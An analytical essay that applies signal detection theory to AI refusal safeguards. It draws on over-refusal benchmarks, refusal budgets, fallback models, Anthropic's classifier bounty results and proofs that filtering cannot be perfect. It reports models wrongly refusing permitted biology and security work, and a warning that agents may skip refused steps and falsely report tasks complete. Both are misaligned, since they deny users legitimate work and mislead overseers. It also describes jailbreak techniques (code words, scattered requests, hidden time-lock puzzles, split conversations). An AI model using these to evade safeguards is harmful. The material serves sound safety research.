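For newer models, the rate of wrong refusals depends heavily on the test. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on public collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the 250 prompts in XSTest, which has become too easy to distinguish between them. On the 1,319 prompts of OR-Bench-Hard, refusal rates ranged from 6.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 32.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

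The 6.2% includes only the refusals that Opus 5 wrote itself. A separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts, so the service turned away nearly a quarter of them. A test that measured only the model's own refusals would have missed most of these cases.

Some of those refusals may have been correct. OR-Bench uses an automatic filter to keep harmful prompts out of its harmless set, but *DDOR* (2026), which proposes a rival filter, reports that OR-Bench's filter let through 28% of the harmful prompts in a test. A perfect safeguard might therefore still refuse some prompts in the harmless set, though the 28% is the filter's miss rate, not the share of OR-Bench that is harmful.

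Biology has some of the highest rates of wrong refusal. In the main part of their benchmark, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from the most tightly controlled agents and toxins. Across the 19 models, 20.0% of attempts at the human-protein version ended in refusal.

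Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the human-protein version, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so the newer model's extra caution caught nothing more there. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the first group and 81.7% of the most dangerous one. Even the most dangerous prompts were framed as legitimate research, so refusing all of them isn't necessarily ideal. Weidener and colleagues work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and chose tasks from automated research, where one refusal can stop a whole sequence of steps.

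These figures don't measure how often chatbots wrongly refuse requests in ordinary use. The collections consist largely of requests that are hard for safeguards to handle, and most people never ask a chatbot anything that resembles an attack.

### Who bears the cost?

Wrong refusals fall mainly on people whose ordinary work looks suspicious, such as security and biology professionals. This is hard to see in the overall refusal rate. If security professionals sent 1% of a service's requests and the safeguard refused 30% of those, those refusals would add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

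Refusing these users can also cause the kind of harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. A defender who can't get help during a break-in may leave the system exposed for longer, while the intruder may be using a model that refuses nothing. A single K for all requests doesn't account for the fact that a wrong refusal in the middle of an attack does far more harm than one that interrupts a student's revision.

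In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), Campbell argues that the harm from wrong refusals goes unmeasured because most safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success. This harm is also likely to be under-counted because a wrongly refused user usually gives up or goes to another service, while a missed attack that leads to disaster will have victims, an investigation and press coverage. The developer's logs show the refusal but not the work the user failed to finish.

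The harm from a wrong refusal is even harder to see in automated work. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an AI agent working alone may skip the refused step, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could even report the task as complete.

### What a refusal budget implies

Developers often avoid choosing K by setting a refusal budget. They decide what share of harmless requests the safeguard may refuse, set the threshold to match, and accept the resulting detection rate. Anthropic, for example, has calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1% of harmless requests.

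Scurich and colleagues point out that fixing either error rate avoids having to compare how bad the two errors are. In their airport example, they fix the share of riskier passengers who wrongly get the quicker check. If d′ is 1, holding that share to 10% means denying the quicker check to about 60% of low-risk passengers, and holding it to 1% means denying it to about 90%.

A refusal budget is practical because a developer can check it on ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is harmless, without knowing how many attacks there are. But choosing a budget still amounts to choosing a cost ratio, because every threshold is the best one for some value of K. Rearranging the formula from the previous section gives that value:

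K = ((1 − p) / p) / e^(d′t − d′²/2)

Suppose the budget is 0.05% and d′ is 4. The top 0.05% of a bell curve lies above 3.29, so t is 3.29. The exponent is then 4 × 3.29 − 8, or about 5.16, and β is about 175. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, K is about 570. If 1 in 1,000,000 is an attack, K is about 5,700. The safeguard behaves the same way in both cases, missing 24% of attacks. A developer that doesn't know which attack rate is right therefore doesn't know, to within a factor of ten, how much weight it is giving a missed attack.

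In the running example, a budget of 0.05% would imply a K of only about 46, and the safeguard would miss 61% of attacks. A developer that believed K was 1,000 would contradict its own view by choosing that budget.

A budget also stays fixed when circumstances change. Suppose a developer sets a wrong-refusal budget of 0.05% because it believes that K is 5,700 and the attack rate is 1 in 1,000,000. If attacks then became ten times as common, the expected-cost rule would raise wrong refusals to 0.33% and cut missed attacks from 24% to 10%, but a developer that kept to its budget would leave the threshold unchanged.

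If the budget for wrong refusals stays fixed when the classifier improves, the whole gain goes to catching attacks. Suppose K is 570, the attack rate is 1 in 100,000 and d′ rises from 4 to 5. Keeping the budget at 0.05% cuts missed attacks from 24% to 4.4%, while the expected-cost rule would reduce both errors, cutting missed attacks to 7% and wrong refusals to 0.02%. A developer that keeps the same budget therefore treats missed attacks as worse relative to wrong refusals each time it improves the classifier.

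The same calculation works on test results. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action or hold back in workplace scenarios. The models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. If these pooled figures came from a single observer with equal-width bell curves, d′ would be 2.9 and β about 0.08.

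That would be the right balance if cases that call for holding back were as common as cases that don't, and one wrong action were as bad as about 13 needless stops. If only 1 real case in 10,000 called for holding back, the same behaviour would make sense only if a wrong action were as bad as more than 100,000 needless stops. That ratio might be reasonable for deleting a hospital's records, but it would be hard to justify for sending an awkward email.

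### Responses between yes and no

A safeguard has options between a full answer and a refusal. Engineers who design pattern-recognition systems use Chow's reject option, named after the engineer C. K. Chow. When the evidence is unclear, the system declines to classify the case and passes it on, for instance to a person. In this term, "reject" means declining to decide, not refusing the request.

This takes two thresholds. The safeguard answers requests that score below the lower one, refuses those above the upper one and gives some middle response to those in between. Two numbers determine where the thresholds go. Let c be what the middle response costs a harmless user, as a share of the cost of a refusal, and let a be the share of a missed attack's harm that an attacker can still do with it. The middle response is then better than a full answer when the odds of an attack are above

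c / (K × (1 − a))

and refusal is better than the middle response when the odds are above

(1 − c) / (a × K)

The first number is smaller than the second only if a + c is less than 1. So a middle response is never worth giving if it hurts harmless users half as much as a refusal and still lets attackers do half the harm a full answer would. A good middle response has to withhold something that attackers need and most other users don't.

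Asking users to clarify why they want to know something is little trouble for the legitimate ones, but it helps only if attackers are less likely to give a convincing reason. Suppose 90% of legitimate users can give a convincing reason and 45% of attackers can invent one. A convincing reply then halves the odds of an attack, which in the running example has the same effect as lowering the suspicion score by 0.23.

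Models may also misread a user's claim to be authorised. In the competition data, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. They suggest that models link such claims with jailbreaks, which often include them. When they rewrote requests to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because they describe rewriting requests that the models had already refused, and a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first.

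OpenAI trains its models to adjust how much they say. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives general information without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, one grader scores the answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while a fully safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can without lowering its safety score.

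Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two requests for the same details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. An older OpenAI model, o3, answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5, trained with safe-completions, withheld the details in response to the engineering version too, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft questions for the manufacturer.

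Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they had safe-completion training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where they scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. Much of the gain on malicious requests may come from the scoring, which gives a bare refusal a 1, the lowest mark, and an answer with safety advice at least a 2.

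On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues also compared released models on the same prompts and rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

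Human raters compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts without using OpenAI's policy as a guide. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the controlled pair and the outside raters make this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

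A safeguard can fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing, as sometimes happens with Claude Fable 5. Suppose the weaker model's answer is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal and gives an attacker nothing useful. In the running example, β then falls from 10 to 1 and the best threshold from 2.27 to 1.5. Missed attacks fall from 23% to 6.7%. The safeguard diverts 6.7% of harmless requests, compared with the 1.2% it used to refuse, but the total loss falls by more than half because each diversion does so little harm.

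### Does the weaker model give attackers nothing useful?

If the weaker model does help attackers, the best threshold changes little but the total loss changes a great deal. The table compares four policies for a million requests in the running example, with losses in units of one wrong refusal.

| Policy | Harmless requests diverted | Harmless requests refused | Attacks answered in full | Total loss |
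|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse above 2.27 | 0 | 11,700 | 23 | 34,900 |
| Fall back above 1.5; attackers gain nothing from it | 66,800 | 0 | 7 | 13,400 |
| Fall back above 1.73; attackers can still do half the harm | 41,700 | 0 | 10 | 59,300 |
| Fall back from 1.73 to 2.46, refuse above that; attackers who are diverted can still do half the harm | 34,800 | 6,900 | 10 | 30,300 |

If the weaker model still lets attackers do half the harm, replacing every refusal with a fallback to that model is worse than refusing. The two options break even when the weaker model allows about 23% of the harm. Even a fallback that allows more than that is useful for moderately suspicious requests, as long as the safeguard still refuses the most suspicious ones.

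No published test seems to have measured how much harm attackers can still do with a fallback model. The nearest evidence concerns partial answers from a model working without a fallback. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts for *OpenSafeIntent* and tested 20 models on them. Each set presents the same task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. An AI grader judged the answers.

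On the ambiguous prompts, the grader judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers, even though the high-level answers left out step-by-step detail. General explanations can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Only 19% of answers were judged unsafe when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since models may have kept their answers general on the riskier ones. The grader also agreed less closely with human raters on ambiguous prompts than on the others.

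These percentages are not shares of harm, so they can't be entered directly in the table. They do suggest that a partial answer can still help an attacker even with detail removed.

A weaker model might give attackers less help because it has less knowledge to offer, but it won't necessarily refuse more often. On the 15 prompts that every model should refuse, Weidener and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused every time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 11% of the time. Google's two models showed a similar gap, at 96% and 45%. A developer that diverts attackers to a smaller model like these is relying on the model's lack of knowledge to limit the help they get.

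Anthropic's models show the opposite pattern in Jordan's data. Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of a standard set of harmful prompts, slightly more than Opus 5 and its classifier together stopped. But Haiku also refused a third of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. This undermines the other assumption, that fallback is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. If the fallback model refused a third of the harmless requests it received, fallback would be about 0.4 times as bad as a refusal on average. The best threshold would then be 1.96, and the safeguard would miss 15% of attacks.

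The case for fallback is strongest if the public can already use the weaker model. A refused attacker could turn to that model himself, so diverting him there gives him nothing new, provided that diverted requests face the same safeguards as any others. The harm of a missed attack is then only what the stronger model adds. If the stronger model adds half of the total harm, K is 500 and the best threshold is 1.73, as in the third row of the table. But fallback now beats refusal at every score, because refusing would not have prevented the other half.

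## Which errors remain at every threshold, and what reduces them?

As long as the scores of attacks and harmless requests overlap, no threshold can eliminate both missed attacks and refusals of harmless requests. The amount of overlap determines how low the two error rates can go together.

With equal-width bell curves, at least one error rate is always Φ(−d′/2) or higher, which is 6.7% when d′ is 3. A threshold at or below the midpoint between the two averages, which is d′/2 from each, wrongly refuses at least that share of harmless requests, and one at or above the midpoint misses at least that share of attacks. To get both rates under 1%, a developer needs a d′ of at least 4.65.

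The total loss also has a minimum. This table shows it for the running example, where 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and K is 1,000.

| d′ | Best threshold | Wrong refusals | Missed attacks | Total loss per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: accept everything | 0% | 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.25% | 96% | 99,000 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 71,700 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% | 34,900 |
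| 4 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 8% | 12,700 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 0.15% | 2% | 3,600 |

Raising d′ from 3 to 4 cuts wrong refusals from 1.2% to 0.5% and missed attacks from 23% to 8%. The total loss falls by almost two-thirds. Changing only the threshold could not achieve this, because 34,900 is already the lowest possible loss when d′ is 3.

The safeguard with a d′ of 1 wrongly refuses fewer requests than the one with a d′ of 4, but only because it stops hardly anything. A low rate of wrong refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that a safeguard is good.

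### Requests with identical wording

Some overlap exists because the classifier assesses requests poorly. Uppaal and colleagues found that models often treated an ambiguous request differently when its wording changed slightly. A better classifier could remove that noise.

Changing the threshold can't add information that the request doesn't contain. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, includes the question of which documents are needed to verify someone's identity. A notary might ask this before a signing, and so might someone planning to impersonate another person. A classifier that reads only the question must give both the same score.

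*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) expresses the correct label, harmful or harmless, as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the sender's intent and C is the context, such as whether the sender has authorisation. A classifier may see only the text.

Human experts also find some requests hard to classify. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts had to discuss borderline requests because the right category often depended on authorisation, which the request left unclear. They put 50 requests in an "ambiguity" category, where either limited help or a refusal would be plausible.

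This limits how much a measured d′ can show. Yuan and colleagues labelled the intent behind each test prompt from the prompt alone, and acknowledge that such labels are subjective. A model that matches them perfectly is good at sorting wording, but may still be unable to tell which senders mean harm.

If the score contains no information, d′ is 0 and every request has the same odds of being an attack, so the safeguard can only treat them all alike. The expected loss per request is p × K if it accepts everything and 1 − p if it refuses everything. Accepting is therefore better if β is above 1, and refusing is better if β is below 1. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because as d′ approaches 0, ln(β)/d′ goes to infinity if β is above 1 and to minus infinity if β is below 1.

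In the running example, β is 10. Accepting everything gives a loss of 100,000 per million requests and refusing everything gives a loss of about 1,000,000, so a safeguard with no useful evidence should accept everything. If K were above 10,000, it should refuse everything.

Reed warblers seem close to this extreme when an egg looks like their own. In Thorogood and Davies's study, they rarely rejected lookalike eggs, even when cuckoos were common, unless they had just seen a model cuckoo at the nest. If a bird can't tell the eggs apart and ejects one at random, it will usually destroy one of its own, so accepting them all may be its best policy. Seeing a cuckoo raises the odds that one of the eggs is a cuckoo's, even though the eggs look the same as before. It may also make the birds inspect their eggs more carefully, which would raise d′.

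A safeguard that blocks a whole subject is at the opposite extreme. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 questions about a dangerous microbe comes from an attacker, that attackers' questions look like everyone else's, and that a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 wrong refusals. Then β is 0.1, and the best policy is to refuse every question, including 999 harmless ones for each attack. Claude Fable 5.2's block on most biology research tasks may reflect a calculation like this. A developer that wants to help biologists without answering every such question needs another cue, such as a verified identity.

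*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that a safe partial answer may still be possible when harmful and benign requests have identical wording. Earlier conversations might also provide evidence of intent, though the benefit is untested.

### Can better instructions help?

An easy way to change a model's refusals is to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested whether this makes models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more willing to refuse.

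They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. The prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family included vague prompts, explicit ones, and explicit ones with a fallback rule for unclear cases. Ten of the models received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. They calculated d′ from the two rates in the usual way, and also the criterion:

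c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint to the threshold, or t − d′/2. The model refuses more readily when c is lower. At the best threshold, c equals ln(β)/d′.

The effect sizes below are partial eta-squared values, which give the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
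|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Prompt family | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.19 |

All 13 models refused more readily when prompts prioritised refusing (average c of 0.30) than when they prioritised answering (average c of 0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, switching from the first kind of prompt to the second would cut wrong refusals from 6.7% to 4.0% and raise missed attacks from 18% to 26%. Raising β from about 2 to nearly 4 would have the same effect.

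Clearer prompts also made models stricter, reducing the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while the average d′ hardly changed. Rewriting a system prompt therefore seems mainly to move the threshold. The choice of model affects d′ much more, with values ranging from 0.98 for one DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The figures for the three commercial models are much less certain. To limit costs, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested Gemini, GPT-6 Astra (d′ of 3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88) on only 28 to 30 requests each. Only 8 of the 28 requests that every model received were unsafe. If a model refused seven of those 99% of the time but always answered the eighth, that one request would lower its d′ by about 1.2, the entire gap between Gemini and Claude. The scores also exclude empty responses caused by the provider blocking the answer, so they measure the models' own refusals and not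 the full safeguards.

Also, only outright refusals counted as hits, so a model that answered a dangerous request with a safe alternative scored a miss even if it gave no harmful help. An automated pipeline built on a small AI judge labelled the responses. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105, including 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 safe alternatives. Still, the main finding, that prompts affect c more than d′, also held for the ten fully tested models alone.

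### Are models that refuse more any safer?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) reports an audit of 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The audit measured how often each model refused benign prompts (over-refusal) and how often it answered toxic prompts harmfully (harmful compliance). The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03).

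This does not mean that a developer can make a model refuse less without missing more attacks. The table shows OR-Bench results for four of the models. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the error rates.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.13 |
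| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.48 |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mostly in their thresholds, so Llama refuses more requests and complies with fewer harmful ones. Qwen and Airavata have fairly similar thresholds, but Qwen is far better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and makes fewer errors of both kinds.

Over-refusal and harmful compliance would be negatively correlated across the 21 models if the models differed only in threshold, and positively correlated if they differed only in d′. A mixture can produce a correlation near zero. The audit is therefore good evidence that a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to its safety, and it suggests that d′ varies a lot between models. To measure the trade-off within one model, researchers would have to vary that model's threshold.

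Even the correlation is imprecise, since with 21 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.41. Al Hasan and Biswas's two AI judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance. Because the study counted a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, its d′ values are not comparable with Gupta and Tanwisuth's.

Some wrong refusals look avoidable. Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that such models react to surface signals instead of reasoning about intent. Unlike the notary's question, this message doesn't resemble an attack, so a better model could accept it without letting more attacks through.

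### How Anthropic improved its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes a new version of the company's classifiers. Attackers had got past the earlier pair, one for requests and one for answers, by scattering a dangerous request through harmless text or by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. These disguises often make the model's answers worse, but they can hide the harm from a classifier that checks only the request or only the answer.

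The first improvement was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the request as the model writes. An answer about food flavourings looks much more suspicious next to a request that explains that the flavourings are code words.

Anthropic compared this classifier with the old pair by setting the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With one error rate held equal, a difference in the other should reflect how well each system separates harmful from harmless conversations, not how strict it is.

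Anthropic then offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table also includes two later systems.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
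|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so Anthropic put a smaller one in front of it. The small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger, more accurate one, which decides whether to refuse. Because a flag at the first stage only leads to a second check, false alarms there do users little harm.

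Checking requests in two stages saves money, but it doesn't by itself make attacks easier to tell apart from harmless requests, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage had a d′ of 3 and sent 5.5% of harmless requests to the second, it would miss 8% of attacks.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model reads and writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a suspicion score. During training, Anthropic averaged the score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word would not get a whole conversation flagged. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

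Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone.

The probe and the classifier complement each other because they tend to make different mistakes. If two scores have the same d′ and a correlation of ρ, their average has a separability of

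d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Averaging two identical scores (ρ = 1) gains nothing. Averaging two scores that each have a d′ of 3 gives a d′ of about 3.5 if their correlation is 0.5, and 4 if it is 0.125. Anthropic found that the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with another external classifier's. Likewise, in Landy's foggy street, the smell of perfume adds more to the sound of footsteps than a second microphone would.

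In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05%. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning here a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions.

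### How strong is that evidence?

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the version of the original system that Anthropic rebuilt for this comparison refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate ones.

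The 0.05% includes everything the system flagged, even real attacks. If 1 in 10,000 requests were attacks, they could make up to a fifth of the flags, and the rate of wrong refusals could be as low as 0.04%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than it appears from the rates. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust and each query had the same chance of revealing a vulnerability, the newest system would still come out ahead by at least this much about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the two tests.

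A clean record in the bounty programme is limited evidence too. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but according to a footnote in Anthropic's paper, experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system, which the footnote does not cover, may be stronger, but paid volunteers can clearly miss attacks that specialists find.

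Two other problems would not show up in the overall refusal rate. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so it may wrongly refuse scientists more than other users. Anthropic also found that software bugs could act as jailbreaks. If a bug keeps a request from reaching the classifier, improving the score or tightening the threshold won't help.

These improvements also don't help when legitimate users and attackers send identically worded requests. The notary and the impersonator would get the same answer, so reading it alongside the question can't help identify who is asking. Suppose a tenth of attacks in the running example were worded identically to legitimate requests and the safeguard accepted them all. At the thresholds in the first table, raising d′ from 3 to 4 for the remaining attacks would cut total missed attacks from 31% to 17%,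 instead of from 23% to 8%.

### Proofs that filtering cannot be perfect

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that no filter that reads only a model's answers can work perfectly. The proof assumes that the model can disguise an answer in any way the user asks, that the user can reverse the disguise, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden when disguised.

Suppose the filter allows some answers and forbids others. For any allowed answer, some disguise would turn a forbidden text into that answer. The filter can't detect whether the user is applying such a disguise, so to be certain of stopping every forbidden text it must forbid the allowed answer too. The same argument applies to every answer, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

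That is the same choice as when d′ is 0, but the proof involves no probabilities. In the proof, any answer that could be a disguised weapon recipe counts as one. A recipe for mustard could be a coded recipe for mustard gas, but it almost never is, so a developer minimising expected loss can allow it. The proof therefore shows that perfect filtering can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't rule out a low error rate.

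Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes when they apply complicated disguises. Their theorem doesn't cover filters that read the request and answer together, or filters that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic's final system does both. They argue that an attacker could still get past a filter that reads both the request and the answer by asking for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and assembling them afterwards. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem, through measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

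Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different result, about filters that read requests. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^T) is divided by n, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but anyone else is believed to need T squarings, one after another, so extra computers don't help.

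An attacker could lock a harmful instruction with a puzzle like this and hide it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking request. A model with enough time could solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, while a much faster filter would detect nothing unusual. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) would be close to zero for the filter and high for the model, even though both receive the same text.

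The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals when in use. It proves only that some model can be attacked in this way. The model in the proof searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) has since applied the idea to filters in commercial use.

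Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read answers, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It requires a model that produces harmful answers that look exactly like safe ones, and a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise from the text. They conclude that filters outside the model aren't enough for safety on their own. Anthropic's probe partly addresses this because it reads the model's internal activity, but nobody has proved that such probes avoid similar limits.

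In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested for a limit by putting several types of filter around a range of models and giving the filters more and more computing effort. The rate of harmful answers fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. But the researchers used keywords to identify harmful answers, and some of the filters also relied on keywords. The remaining harm may therefore reflect weak filters or labelling mistakes rather than a limit that every filter would face.

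## What changes when attackers adapt to the threshold?

In the running example, attacks have an average score of 3 whatever the safeguard does, but real parasites and jailbreakers change how they look. Sheehan and Reeve think it reasonable to treat cues as fixed over short periods, but over many generations natural selection can change a mimic's cues along with the guard's threshold. Jailbreakers can adapt much faster because they can rewrite a request in minutes.

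Suppose attackers find a disguise that lowers their average score from 3 to 2. If the threshold stays at 2.27, missed attacks rise from 23% to about 60%. Lowering the threshold to 2.15, the new best setting, reduces missed attacks only to 56% and raises wrong refusals from 1.2% to 1.6%. The disguise increases the total loss per million requests from 34,900 to 72,200, and resetting the threshold reduces it to 71,700.

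The developer could insist on missing no more than 23% of attacks, as before. That would take a threshold of 1.27, which would refuse 10% of harmless requests. The total loss would be about 126,000, compared with 100,000 with no safeguard.

### A game between mimic and receiver

Biologists study this kind of contest with game theory. Sheehan and Reeve credit Rufus Johnstone with showing, in 1998, how to model signals that evolve together with the detection thresholds of the animals receiving them. A later model of the same type deals with sexual deception. Some orchids attract male wasps by producing the scent of a female, and bolas spiders catch male moths in a similar way.

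Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, use two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Real females' cues average 0 and mimics' cues average x, so a perfect mimic has an x of 0. A male accepts any cue within a distance y of the female average, on either side. His chances of accepting a real female (A) and a mimic (M) are

A = Φ(y) − Φ(−y)

M = Φ(y − x) − Φ(−y − x)

The male's fitness is his chance of a real mating per encounter, divided by the time and energy that an average encounter costs him. The mimic's fitness is

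(b + M) × g(x)

where b is what the mimic gains without fooling anyone, and g(x) is a multiplier that is lowest for a perfect copy, because accurate mimicry may be expensive. Lehtonen and Whitehead let x and y change in whichever direction increases each party's own fitness, until neither gains by changing further.

If mimicry puts little burden on the mimic, the mimic wins, even when being fooled greatly harms the male. Males become choosier at first, but then "give up" as the mimics improve. Suppose the signals of real females and mimics are normally distributed with the same spread, their averages are 3 standard deviations apart, and the male accepts any signal within 2 standard deviations of the female average. He accepts 95% of real females and 16% of mimics. If the mimics improve until the averages are 0.5 standard deviations apart, he can keep accepting only 16% of mimics by narrowing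 his limit to about 0.23 standard deviations, but he would then reject 82% of real females.

When mimicry greatly reduces the mimic's fitness and being fooled greatly reduces the male's, mimicry disappears. When these reductions are moderate, the outcome depends on how closely the mimic resembles the female at the start, because improving the resemblance helps only a mimic that already resembles her. Lehtonen and Whitehead found few cases in which males kept rejecting some mimics indefinitely. These occurred when mimicry greatly reduced the mimic's fitness and mimics had few other ways to survive or reproduce.

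The proportion of mimics affected how choosy the males became during the contest, but not its final outcome. So although the base rate matters a lot for choosing a threshold today, in the long run it may matter less than how hard it is to produce a good disguise.

A male that rejects everyone has no offspring, so in this model a male that gives up on discriminating accepts everyone. If disguise reduced a safeguard's d′ to zero and β were below 1, a developer might instead refuse all requests on the subject. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* calls it a pooling equilibrium when different kinds of sender all use the same signal and always get the same response.

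Receivers do better in other models. *From Cues to Signals* describes a simulation in which predators could evolve to avoid prey that signalled they were poisonous. Once predators responded to the signal, more harmless prey copied it, but the predators kept using it. Avoidance was still worthwhile if the poison was strong enough, although the mimics raised the strength required.

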